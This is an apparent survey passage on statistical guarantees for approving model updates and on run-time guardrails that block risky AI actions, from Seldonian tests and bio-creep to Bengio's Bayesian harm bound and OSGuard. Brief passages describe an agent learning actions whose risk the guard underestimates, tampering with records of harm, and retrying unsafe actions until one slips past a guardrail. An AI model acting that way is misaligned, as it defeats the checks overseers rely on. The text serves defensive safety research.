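The split matters because a search through many models favours those that did well on the data by luck. Suppose developers generate 100 versions of the alarm that all have a true miss rate of 5%. A version passes if it misses at most 83 of 2,000 urgent cases, which happens about 4.5% of the time. If the versions' results were independent, the best one would have about a 99% chance of passing on the data used to choose it, but only about a 4.5% chance on fresh cases.

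The tolerance δ limits how often the procedure approves a bad candidate, but not the share of approved candidates that are bad. If every candidate has a miss rate just above 5%, the test rejects about 95% of them, but all those it approves are bad. The hospital therefore still needs developers who usually propose good versions.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies the design to control tasks, such as moving a cart past an obstacle without dropping the pole balanced on it. The method uses data collected under another policy to estimate how often a new policy would break each safety rule, because trying out an unsafe policy could be costly or dangerous. Like the standard design, it assumes that the environment does not change.

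### How SPIN compares two forecasts

SPIN, a method by Chandak and colleagues, adapts the Seldonian design to gradually changing environments. It switches to a new policy only if that policy will probably do at least as well as the baseline in the coming episodes. The probability of switching to a worse policy should be at most α, which is 5% in their experiments.

SPIN first estimates how well the candidate would have done in each past episode, although a different policy was in use. It does this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to outcomes of actions that the candidate would have chosen more often. The estimate for one episode is

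Σ w(t) γ^t R(t),

where R(t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount, and w(t) is a product with one factor for each action up to step t. Each factor is the candidate's probability of that action divided by the probability under the policy in use.

Suppose a patient's old policy chooses a high insulin dose 20% of the time and a low dose otherwise, while the candidate policy chooses the high dose 60% of the time. If each episode has one dose, a high-dose episode gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a low-dose episode gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the high dose brings a reward of 10 and the low dose 5, the average weighted reward is 0.2 × 3 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 8. This equals the candidate's own average reward, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

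The estimates are right on average, but they can be very imprecise because the weights multiply. Ten high doses in a row have a weight of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so a single rare episode can dominate the result. Importance sampling also requires that the old policy chose every possible action with some minimum probability, and that these probabilities were recorded. SPIN therefore favours candidates that keep some randomness, since their data may be used to test later candidates. The hospital alarm does not need importance sampling as long as its alerts do not affect the recorded outcomes, because developers can run a new version on old records.

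SPIN then fits a curve to the candidate's estimated returns over time and extends it to the coming episodes. Suppose the candidate's estimated return fell steadily from 80 to 60 over the last 20 episodes, while the baseline's stayed at 65. A method that assumes stationarity would compare averages and choose the candidate, whose average is 70 against the baseline's 65. A straight-line forecast puts the candidate's return at about 59 in the next episode, so SPIN would keep the baseline. In their proof and experiments, Chandak and colleagues use a sum of sine and cosine waves instead of a straight line.

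A forecast alone is not enough, because the estimates contain a lot of noise. SPIN measures the uncertainty with the wild bootstrap, a method that generates alternative histories from the one that was observed:

1. Compute the residuals, which are the gaps between the fitted curve and the estimates for each episode.
2. Reverse the sign of each residual with a probability of one half, and add the results to the fitted curve.
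3. Fit a new curve to this artificial history and compute its forecast.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

Each residual stays with its own episode, so noisy episodes remain noisy. This is important because importance sampling makes some estimates much less precise than others. For every artificial history, SPIN divides the change in the forecast by its estimated standard error. If t* is the value that only a share α/2 of these ratios exceed, the lower bound on the candidate's future performance is

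forecast − t* × standard error of the forecast.

The upper bound for the baseline comes from the opposite end of its own distribution.

SPIN uses the training data to choose a candidate, the policy with the highest lower bound on performance. This favours policies whose performance is both good and well established. It then computes new bounds from the test data. If the candidate's lower bound is 62 and the baseline's upper bound is 60, SPIN switches to the candidate. If the candidate's lower bound is 58, SPIN keeps the baseline, even if the candidate's forecast is higher. With α = 5%, each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the probability that both are correct is at least 95%. SPIN then collects more episodes and repeats the procedure.

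### Results in two simulations

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulations. In one, a recommender system suggested products to a user whose interest in each product varied with the seasons. In the other, the policy set the insulin dose before each meal for a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the patient's blood sugar level and the size of the meal. Each episode was one day, and the patient's response to insulin changed over time. In both simulations, the baseline was close to the best policy at the start.

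The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method chose a policy worse than the baseline in the recommender simulation. The figures in brackets are the average improvement over the baseline, on a normalised scale. All figures are averages over 1,000 settings of each method at each speed of change.

| Method | No change | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 (0.62) | 4.7 (0.28) | 6.4 (0.21) | 6.6 (0.18) |
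| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0.0 (0.85) | 19.8 (0.12) | 15.3 (0.07) | 11.9 (0.07) |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 (0.73) | 37.6 (0.22) | 40.2 (0.16) | 38.6 (0.19) |

SPIN did much better than the other methods when the environment changed, but its rate of unsafe choices exceeded the 5% target at the two higher speeds. When nothing changed, SPIN improved on the baseline less than the method that assumes stationarity, because SPIN allows for a trend. In the diabetes simulation, the two methods improved by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept the rate of unsafe choices near the target. This is encouraging because the patient's response did not have to follow the kind of curve SPIN assumes.

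The method that assumes stationarity was most dangerous when change was slow. Suppose a candidate was 5 points better than the baseline on average in the past but will be 2 points worse in the next episodes. If the uncertainty about the past average is 3 points, the 5-point advantage exceeds it and the method switches to the candidate. Faster change makes the results fluctuate more, which could raise the uncertainty to 8 points. The method would then keep the baseline. Fast change thus made the method safer by keeping it from switching, and its improvement over the baseline fell from 0.12 to 0.07. Slower change isn't always more dangerous, though, since the method made no unsafe choices when nothing changed.

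### What SPIN leaves open

SPIN assumes that performance follows a smooth curve and that the system's own actions do not drive the change. Even if both assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the intervals reach the intended confidence as the number of past episodes grows without limit. With a finite number of episodes, they may fall short, which could explain some of the excess over 5%. SPIN also reuses test data in later tests, so the tests are not independent. Waiting for entirely new data each time would make updates very slow. Chandak and colleagues found that reusing data caused little error compared with falsely assuming stationarity, but all their evidence comes from simulations.

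SPIN's guarantee is also only relative to the baseline. If the old alarm's miss rate has drifted up to 6%, a new version with a rate of 5.8% would be an improvement but would still break the hospital's 5% limit. Rejecting the new version would leave the hospital with an old alarm that also breaks the limit. The hospital therefore has to compare each new version with the limit as well as with the old alarm, and it needs a fallback that relies on neither alarm, such as more frequent checks by nurses.

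### Guarantees for a changing mix of people

If the proportions of groups such as races or age groups change but the people within each group stay the same, the hospital can get a guarantee without forecasting a trend. Giguere extends the Seldonian test to this kind of change, called demographic shift.

Such a shift can make a fair model unfair. Suppose a model accepts 70% of women and 50% of men in group A, and 50% of women and 70% of men in group B. If the groups are equally large, it accepts 60% of each sex. If group A grows to 80% of applicants, it accepts 66% of the women and 54% of the men, even though the model is the same. An ordinary test for equal acceptance rates, run before the shift, could approve this model.

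Giguere gives methods for two situations. If the developers know the new proportions, they can reweight the test data and compute the bound for the new mix. If they know only a range for each proportion, they compute the bound for the worst mix within these ranges. The same approach works for the miss rate. Suppose a new version of the alarm misses 36 of 1,800 younger urgent patients and 10 of 200 older ones. The upper bounds on the two miss rates are 2.76% and 9.0%, each at 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. If older patients make up at most 30% of urgent cases, the overall miss rate is at most

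0.7 × 2.76% + 0.3 × 9.0% = 4.6%,

and the version passes. If their share could rise to 50%, the bound is 5.9% and the version fails.

Giguere tested the methods on data about students, where models had to avoid discriminating by sex while the proportions of races changed after deployment. For all five definitions of fairness, the new methods kept their guarantee after the change, while the standard Seldonian algorithms did not. The extra protection generally made the models less accurate and required more data before the algorithm returned a model. Other methods cover more general shifts, also up to a stated size. All these guarantees depend on the shift staying within its stated limit. The demographic methods would also fail if the older patients themselves became harder to diagnose.

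### Changes that the system causes

Doctors may come to trust an alarm too much or too little, which changes how they treat patients and what data the hospital collects. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows for such changes as long as the expected loss of any possible version of the model changes by at most a fixed amount from one period to the next. Within that limit, the change may depend on everything the system has done before.

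Feng's method can also abstain, leaving a decision to a person at a fixed penalty c. In each period, it divides weight between abstaining and all the versions proposed so far. A version gets weight only if an upper confidence bound on its loss is below c plus a small margin. Several approval rules, from cautious to permissive, determine the weights, and rules that would have led to lower losses in the past gain more influence. The method can therefore learn to approve updates quickly while the data are stable and to abstain more when new versions often perform worse than expected.

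The expected average loss is guaranteed to be at most c + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. For example, if leaving a case to a doctor counts as the same loss as a 10% chance of a serious error (c = 10%), and ε is 2%, the expected average loss is at most 12%. This limit is absolute, whereas many older methods are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best available sequence of models, which may itself be poor.

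The method assumes a fixed cost c for leaving a case to a person, but in hospitals doing so may become riskier over time if doctors come to rely on the system and lose practice. The method also needs the true outcome of every case in its monitoring samples. Feng excludes models that predict the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it. Similarly, when an alert prevents an emergency, the hospital cannot observe what would have happened without the alert.

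### How errors accumulate over many updates

Wrong approvals accumulate over repeated tests, as false alarms do in monitoring. Suppose the hospital runs 52 independent tests a year, each at the 5% level, and every candidate is barely unacceptable. The probability of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

The remedy is also the same, to divide the 5% among the tests. If the hospital does not know how many updates there will be, it can test update k at the level

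α/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum of these levels telescopes and never exceeds α. The first update is tested at 2.5%, the second at 0.83%, and the 52nd at only 0.0018%. The hospital's risk of making any wrong approval is at most the sum of the levels, so it stays within 5% even if the tests are not independent.

Lower levels require more data. The table gives the approximate number of urgent cases needed for the 52nd update to pass if the new version misses 4% of them.

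| How the hospital sets the levels | Level of the 52nd test | Risk of any wrong approval | Urgent cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 5% | Up to 93% in a year | 1,300 |
| 5% divided equally among 52 tests | 0.096% | At most 5% in a year | 4,600 |
| α/(k(k + 1)) | 0.0018% | At most 5% for ever | 8,100 |

A hospital with 500 urgent cases per quarter would need four years to collect 8,100. It therefore can't test a new version every week on fresh cases and keep a meaningful guarantee. It would do better to test only the versions expected to bring a large improvement.

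Reusing the same test cases saves data, but because developers build each new version on one that passed, the new version depends on those cases even if the developers never see them. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, give a correction that covers every possible sequence of approvals and rejections. With K candidates at each step and the option of keeping the old model, the correction divides the significance level for step t by (K + 1)^t. With one candidate per step, the divisor at the tenth update is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Without the correction, at a level of 5%, the alarm must catch all of 59 urgent cases to show that its miss rate is at most 5%. With it, the alarm must catch all of 194 at the tenth update. Testing on that many cases is feasible, but the correction is valid only if developers learn nothing from the test cases except which versions passed.

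### Gradual decline through correct approvals

Safety can decline even if no test ever gives a wrong result. Suppose the hospital accepts a new alarm if its miss rate is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the current one's, perhaps because the new one is cheaper. The miss rate can then rise from 4% to 5.5% in three updates, each of which satisfies the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

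Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem in simulations. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients a model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. A new version was acceptable if it was better than its predecessor on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

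Developers can get around this rule, even unintentionally. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Every version was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower.

The table compares five approval policies by sensitivity, in percent. For the "steady decline" and "rise and fall" simulations, it shows the sensitivity of the last approved model. The last column shows the average sensitivity over a whole simulation in which every proposed version was 4 points better than the current one on both measures.

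| Approval policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Compare with the latest model | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| Limit bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

Comparing each version only with the latest one led to bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive updates, and sensitivity fell by about 7 points. Comparing each version with the first model instead prevented this but didn't protect later gains. When the quality of the proposals rose and fell, this policy approved many poor versions that still beat the original.

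Feng and colleagues' remedy is to compare each candidate with every model approved so far. They count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any of these, and they limit the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent updates. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 periods. Each candidate is tested against the oldest model first and the newest last, and testing stops if it fails. A bad candidate must pass the first test it should fail to be approved, so the error level does not have to be divided among the comparisons.

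The policy uses part of its error budget to test each candidate and recovers that part when the test drops out of the window. Otherwise, the budget would eventually become too small for the policy to approve anything. But the guarantee then applies to each window separately, so bad approvals can still add up over many windows.

A more generous policy gives developers extra budget whenever a new version proves better than the last version that earned extra budget. It allows more bad approvals in exchange for more good ones. Developers cannot earn budget by switching back and forth between two equally good models, because each reward requires evidence that the new version is better. In the simulations, the two policies prevented most of the decline but were slower to adopt large improvements than the simpler rules.

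These results assume a constant population. In a simulation where the patients changed but the ranking of the models did not, the error limits still held. The policies failed when the ranking changed over time, because a version that was worse on average could look better for a while and be approved. In that case, the final sensitivity was 63% under the policy that limits the number of bad approvals and 77% if the model was never updated. Feng and colleagues recommend using their methods only if the ranking is reasonably stable. They also suggest that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval only in between.

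The hospital can cap bio-creep by testing every version against the 5% limit as well as against earlier versions. Small losses could then add up from 4% to 5%, but not past 5% unless a test is wrong or the patients change.

### Limiting what an update may change

Developers can also restrict the update itself. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region of parameter values within which every model provably meets a specification. If training moves the parameters outside this region, the method moves them back to a point inside it. In the small network from the section on formal verification, the output stays within its limit of 1.5 for every weight w between 0 and 1.5. If retraining raised w to 1.6, the method would reduce it to 1.5.

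The proof holds whatever data and training algorithm the developers use, so the method is attractive for systems that learn continually. In tests on continual learning and on adapting large pretrained models, it prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without such a proof. Unlike the verification-preserving updates for cars and robots, it does not revise a model of the environment. The proof covers only the stated specification, so the hospital would still have to test the new alarm's miss rate.

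Usama and Qadir certify the more modest claim that an update changed decisions only where the developers intended. Before training, the developers declare a region of inputs, for example all patients over 80, and publish a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that they cannot alter it later. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the region on which the old and new models make different decisions. The hospital can measure it without knowing patients' outcomes, by running both models on the same patients and comparing the decisions.

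After 172 cases with no changed decisions outside the region, an anytime-valid test can certify with 95% confidence that leakage is at most 2%. Recomputing an ordinary 95% bound after every five cases is much riskier, and in simulations it wrongly certified 33% of updates whose true leakage was exactly 2%.

Most of the study measures how often real updates change answers they were not meant to change. Usama and Qadir trained language models on new tasks and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions before and after training. Medical training changed 22% of a model's answers to medical questions, as intended, but also 10% of its other answers. Accuracy on the other questions rose by only 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of these changes. Another update trained the model to label science and technology news as business. The model partly learned to prefer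 the letter that marked the business option, and it changed 22% of its answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, it changed only 8%.

The most effective remedy was to penalise the new model during training when its answers to ordinary questions differed from the old model's. Many updates then qualified for a certificate of at most 5% leakage after a few hundred to a few thousand questions. However, one of the two main models lost part of a small improvement in its medical answers.

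The leakage bounds certified for successive updates can be added up. If four updates each have a leakage of at most 5%, the final model differs from the original outside the declared regions on at most 20% of all inputs. After 20 such updates the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. The error levels also have to shrink from one update to the next, as in the weekly tests.

A low leakage rate is weak protection against rare but serious errors. Suppose the hospital certifies that an update changed at most 1% of decisions about inpatients under 80. If 5% of these patients are urgent, all the changes could be new misses, and the miss rate among urgent patients could rise by 20 percentage points. To rule this out, the hospital would have to measure leakage among urgent patients alone, which requires knowing the outcomes.

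The method also requires decisions that are easy to compare. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies even though the model had not changed, and no update qualified for a certificate.

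## Blocking risky actions while the system is still learning

A model that has passed every test can still make a disastrous decision in a case unlike those tested. Suppose the hospital adds a system that sets patients' insulin doses and learns from the results. Adaptive methods become more cautious after an error, which corrects the average but comes too late for a patient who has received a fatal dose. Risks also accumulate across actions, as they do for the drone in the wind. If each action carries a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through 25 actions without one is about 7%.

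A system that is still learning needs a guardrail, a check at run time that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The system can then abstain, ask a person, or hand over to a simple controller such as a fixed dosing table. None of these fallbacks is automatically safe. Withholding insulin can kill a patient, a doctor may not answer in time, and a car on a motorway cannot abstain from steering. Engineers therefore have to show that the fallback is safe in every situation where the guardrail might trigger it. This is easiest for a simple controller, because engineers can often prove how it behaves.

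### Learning with the answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a type of learning algorithm that, for each case, either predicts the answer or returns "I don't know". When it returns "I don't know", it receives the true answer or a noisy observation of it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound.

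This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, so covariate shift cannot break it. It does require that the rule linking cases to answers is on the algorithm's list of hypotheses and stays the same, so concept drift can break it.

The simplest such algorithm keeps every hypothesis that is consistent with the data. It returns an answer if all of these hypotheses agree on it, and "I don't know" if they disagree. After each "I don't know", it sees the true answer, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses it returns "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. In a medical version of one of Li and colleagues' examples, one of ten drugs causes a dangerous reaction unless the patient also takes a specific second drug from the ten. There are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses about which two drugs these are, so the algorithm returns "I don't know" at most 89 times, although there are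 1,024 possible combinations of drugs.

But somebody has to find the true answer, and giving the patient the unknown combination would be the worst way to do it. Li and colleagues designed the framework mainly for exploration, where the learner tries an option because it is unknown. In their route-finding example, the learner provisionally assumes that an unknown road has zero travel cost, so it takes that road. Where actions can be dangerous, a guardrail must instead block the unknown option until a pharmacologist or a laboratory supplies the answer.

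The number of refusals can also be very large. To learn a single probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the standard algorithm needs about 18,400 observations, and it answers "I don't know" at each one. Some rules require far more refusals. Suppose a patient is at risk only if certain findings, out of 40 possible ones, are all present. An algorithm that guesses "no risk" when it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that is not allowed to make mistakes can need on the order of a million "I don't know" answers. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study how allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of refusals.

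### Refusing predictions to hold an error rate

Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues (2017), in *SafePredict*, do without a list of hypotheses. Their method works on top of any predictor and decides at random whether to pass on each prediction or refuse it. If w is the probability of passing it on, each outcome changes the odds as follows:

new w/(1 − w) = old w/(1 − w) × e^(−η(loss − ε)).

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, ε is the accepted error rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With ε at 5%, 19 correct predictions offset one error, as in adaptive conformal inference.

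The rule comes from a theory about combining the advice of several experts. SafePredict has two, the predictor and a dummy that always refuses and always counts as having a loss of ε. The theory ensures that the combination loses little more than the dummy, so over T cases

Σ [w · loss + (1 − w)ε] ≤ εT + a small term.

Subtracting Σ (1 − w)ε from both sides gives Σ w · loss ≤ ε Σ w + the small term. The expected number of errors is therefore at most ε times the expected number of predictions, plus the small term. If SafePredict starts with w = 1/2 and uses the best η, the exact bound is

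error rate ≤ ε + 1.67(1 − ε)√V / T*,

where T* is the expected number of predictions and V, the variance of that number, is never larger than T*. The error rate here is the expected number of errors divided by T*.

For a target of 5%, the bound can be as high as 10% after 1,000 predictions. The best η depends on V, which nobody knows in advance. The practical version multiplies the excess over the target by 3.4, so its bound is 22% after 1,000 predictions and 6.7% after 100,000. But the guarantee holds for any sequence of data. In a revised version of their paper, Kocak and colleagues explain that an adversary may even know the current w when choosing the next case, as long as it cannot foresee the random draw.

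How often SafePredict refuses depends on the predictor's long-run error rate. If that rate is below the target, SafePredict refuses only a finite number of times. If it stays well above the target, SafePredict refuses almost everything, which the revised definition explicitly counts as valid.

SafePredict can also keep refusing to predict after the predictor has improved. Suppose the predictor's error rate is 15% in the first half of the data and 2.5% in the second. SafePredict almost stops predicting in the first half and has still not recovered by the end, because the error rate over the whole period is 8.75%. Kocak and colleagues therefore move a small share of the refusal probability back to predicting after every case. If this share is proportional to 1/T, the error guarantee becomes only slightly weaker.

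They tested SafePredict on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a target error rate of 8%. Halfway through, they swapped the meanings of the labels to create a sudden and complete concept drift. A common method that refuses predictions with low confidence scores then exceeded the target. SafePredict kept the error rate near the target but refused more often. The best combination used both methods and discarded all older data whenever SafePredict refused more than half of the last 100 predictions that had passed the confidence check.

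SafePredict suits the hospital's alarm, where a nurse can check the patient when it refuses a prediction. It is less suitable for insulin doses because it decides whether to refuse based only on how often the predictor has been wrong. At any given moment, it is therefore as likely to let through a lethal recommendation as a harmless one. It also needs the outcome of every case, and nobody can observe what a blocked dose would have done.

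### A harm bound from the most cautious credible theory

A guardrail needs a risk estimate for each action it checks. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives this estimate from a set of theories about the world. Each theory gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm from every possible action. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates each theory's prior probability to a posterior probability. The resulting risk estimate could serve as the verifier in the guaranteed-safe-AI design.

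Suppose there are two theories about a proposed insulin dose. The risk of harm is 0.1% under theory A, which has a posterior probability of 90%, and 40% under theory B, which has the remaining 10%. The weighted average is 4.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the dose even though the patient's risk is 40% if B is true. Bengio and colleagues look for a bound on the risk that holds whichever theory is true.

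Their first result applies to independent observations from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product. Here that is B, with 4% against 0.09% for A, so the bound is B's harm probability, 40%. After enough data, the harm probability under the chosen theory is never lower than the true one, because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so any other theory with a larger product must have a higher harm probability. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

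The second result allows the data to change. A theory now gives probabilities for whole sequences of observations, so it can describe trends, seasons and reactions to the system's own actions. The true theory may never become the most probable one, but with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior, at every moment.

The proof follows W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to an observation z, and m(z) the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the expected factor is

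Σ p(z) · m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

For example, suppose the alarm's true miss rate is 5%, the rate is 10% under the only other theory, and each theory has a posterior probability of 50%. The average probability of a miss is then 7.5%. A miss multiplies W by 7.5/5 = 1.5 and a caught case multiplies it by 92.5/95 = 0.974, so the expected factor is 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.974 = 1. A quantity like W that never grows in expectation is called a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in monitoring, the probability that W ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

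To build a guardrail on this, rank the theories by posterior. Call a theory credible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true theory is always credible, and therefore

true harm probability ≤ highest harm probability among the credible theories

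for every action at every step. The guardrail blocks an action if this maximum exceeds the limit.

When α is small, many theories can block an action. Bengio and colleagues' experiment starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, so for δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Each theory can then block actions until the data cut its probability to roughly a twentieth of its initial value.

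### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. There are ten arms, each described by ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that count. Each reward includes random noise. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the bandit explode. The threshold is about the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, so arms with higher average rewards tend to be more dangerous.

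The agent's choices depend on what it has learned, so the distribution of the data changes over time. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several harm limits. If a guardrail blocked all ten arms, the episode ended.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
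| Average | The average over all theories, weighted by posterior | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Bound for independent data | The theory with the largest product | Few | Low |
| Bound for changing data, α near 0 | The highest among many credible theories | Few | Low |
| Bound for changing data, α near 1 | The highest among very few theories | Frequent | Higher, until explosions cut too many episodes short |

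With intermediate values of α, the bound for changing data sometimes performed slightly better than the simple average and sometimes slightly worse. Many explosions occurred even with the cheating guardrail, which uses the true risk, because the limit per action was too high. Keeping the risk over 25 steps below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step.

In a separate test without a guardrail, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the bound for changing data was at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α in this experiment, so it guarantees nothing above α = 0.001. At large values of α, the actual frequency was much higher than the guarantee, but mainly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually below the true risk. An engineer who raises α to earn more reward can therefore lose both the guarantee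 and the protection against the most dangerous actions.

### Where the bound can fail

The bound requires the true theory to be among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and two theories, one that puts the probability of heads at, say, 60% and one that puts it at 40%. The posterior never settles and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory. If heads stands for harm, the guardrail's bound drops to 40% whenever the first theory loses credibility, although the true risk is always 50%. A new disease that none of the hospital's theories describes could mislead a guardrail in the same way.

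Adding more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also lowers each theory's prior. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, and far more theories can then block an action. Some of them will be absurd but impossible to refute, such as a theory that a safe dose will become lethal tomorrow, which fits all the data collected so far. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting excessive caution first among their open problems.

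For language models, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related limit. If a model can produce any finite text, a guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. This result does not show how often a guard would err in practice, so it is not an argument against using one.

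Computation is another obstacle. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for a realistic number of theories, and finding the credible theories is even harder. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both approximately. The theorem assumes exact posteriors, so it would no longer cover the guardrail. Errors in the estimates are especially dangerous if the agent is rewarded for actions that pass the guardrail, because it may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

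An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish the theory "harm has occurred" from the theory "someone has recorded harm". If the agent disables the recording, the data will fit the second theory better, and under that theory unrecorded harm does not count. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, both theories probably remain credible until the records first fail. If tampering counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block it before it happens, but this protection may be lost after a successful attempt.

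### Deferring to a mentor

One way to limit excessive caution is to let the system learn from a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then computes each policy's lowest expected reward across these models and chooses the policy for which that value is highest.

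Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so at each step it may let the mentor act instead. To decide, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and computes how much reward the mentor would earn under them. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

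Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognise it.

The proof uses a "zero-reward model", which agrees with the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no data can favour the true one. If β is high enough, the zero-reward model stays in the agent's set, and every policy that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another action or defers. The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior of the zero-reward model.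 If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 5% requires a β of at least 99.999995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, because the true model and the zero-reward model could both gain weight during that time.

The method allows the environment to change in complicated ways, provided that the agent's set of models includes the true one. With β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. It can still outperform the mentor by choosing the mentor's better actions more often. But the protection applies to all new events, good or bad, so if an epidemic calls for a treatment that nobody has used before, the mentor has to try it first. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The calculations are feasible only for very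 simple sets of models, so designers can use the agent as a guide, but a hospital could not install it.

### Attempts to build such guardrails

Existing guardrails for agents that operate a computer don't have a bound of this kind. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one in which a language model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the model blocks the action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state.

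This feedback helps an honest agent correct itself, but it also gives the agent more attempts. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows 5% of unsafe actions. If an agent proposes ten different unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A guardrail's error rate on a fixed set of actions can therefore understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

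LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is working on a guardrail that would estimate harm with something close to a Bayesian posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI, which centres on a predictor that gives the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The training data separate facts from claims, so a sentence from a website is recorded as something someone wrote, not as a fact. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which is meant to prevent the predictor from developing goals of its own.

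The guardrail compares the risk of an action with the risk of abstaining by taking the difference in their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the probability of harm is 2% with the action and 1% without it, the log-odds are −3.9 and −4.6, and the excess is 0.7. If the excess is above a set threshold, the system withholds its answer, which can trigger a safe fallback. An action with a 2% risk would pass if abstaining were just as risky.

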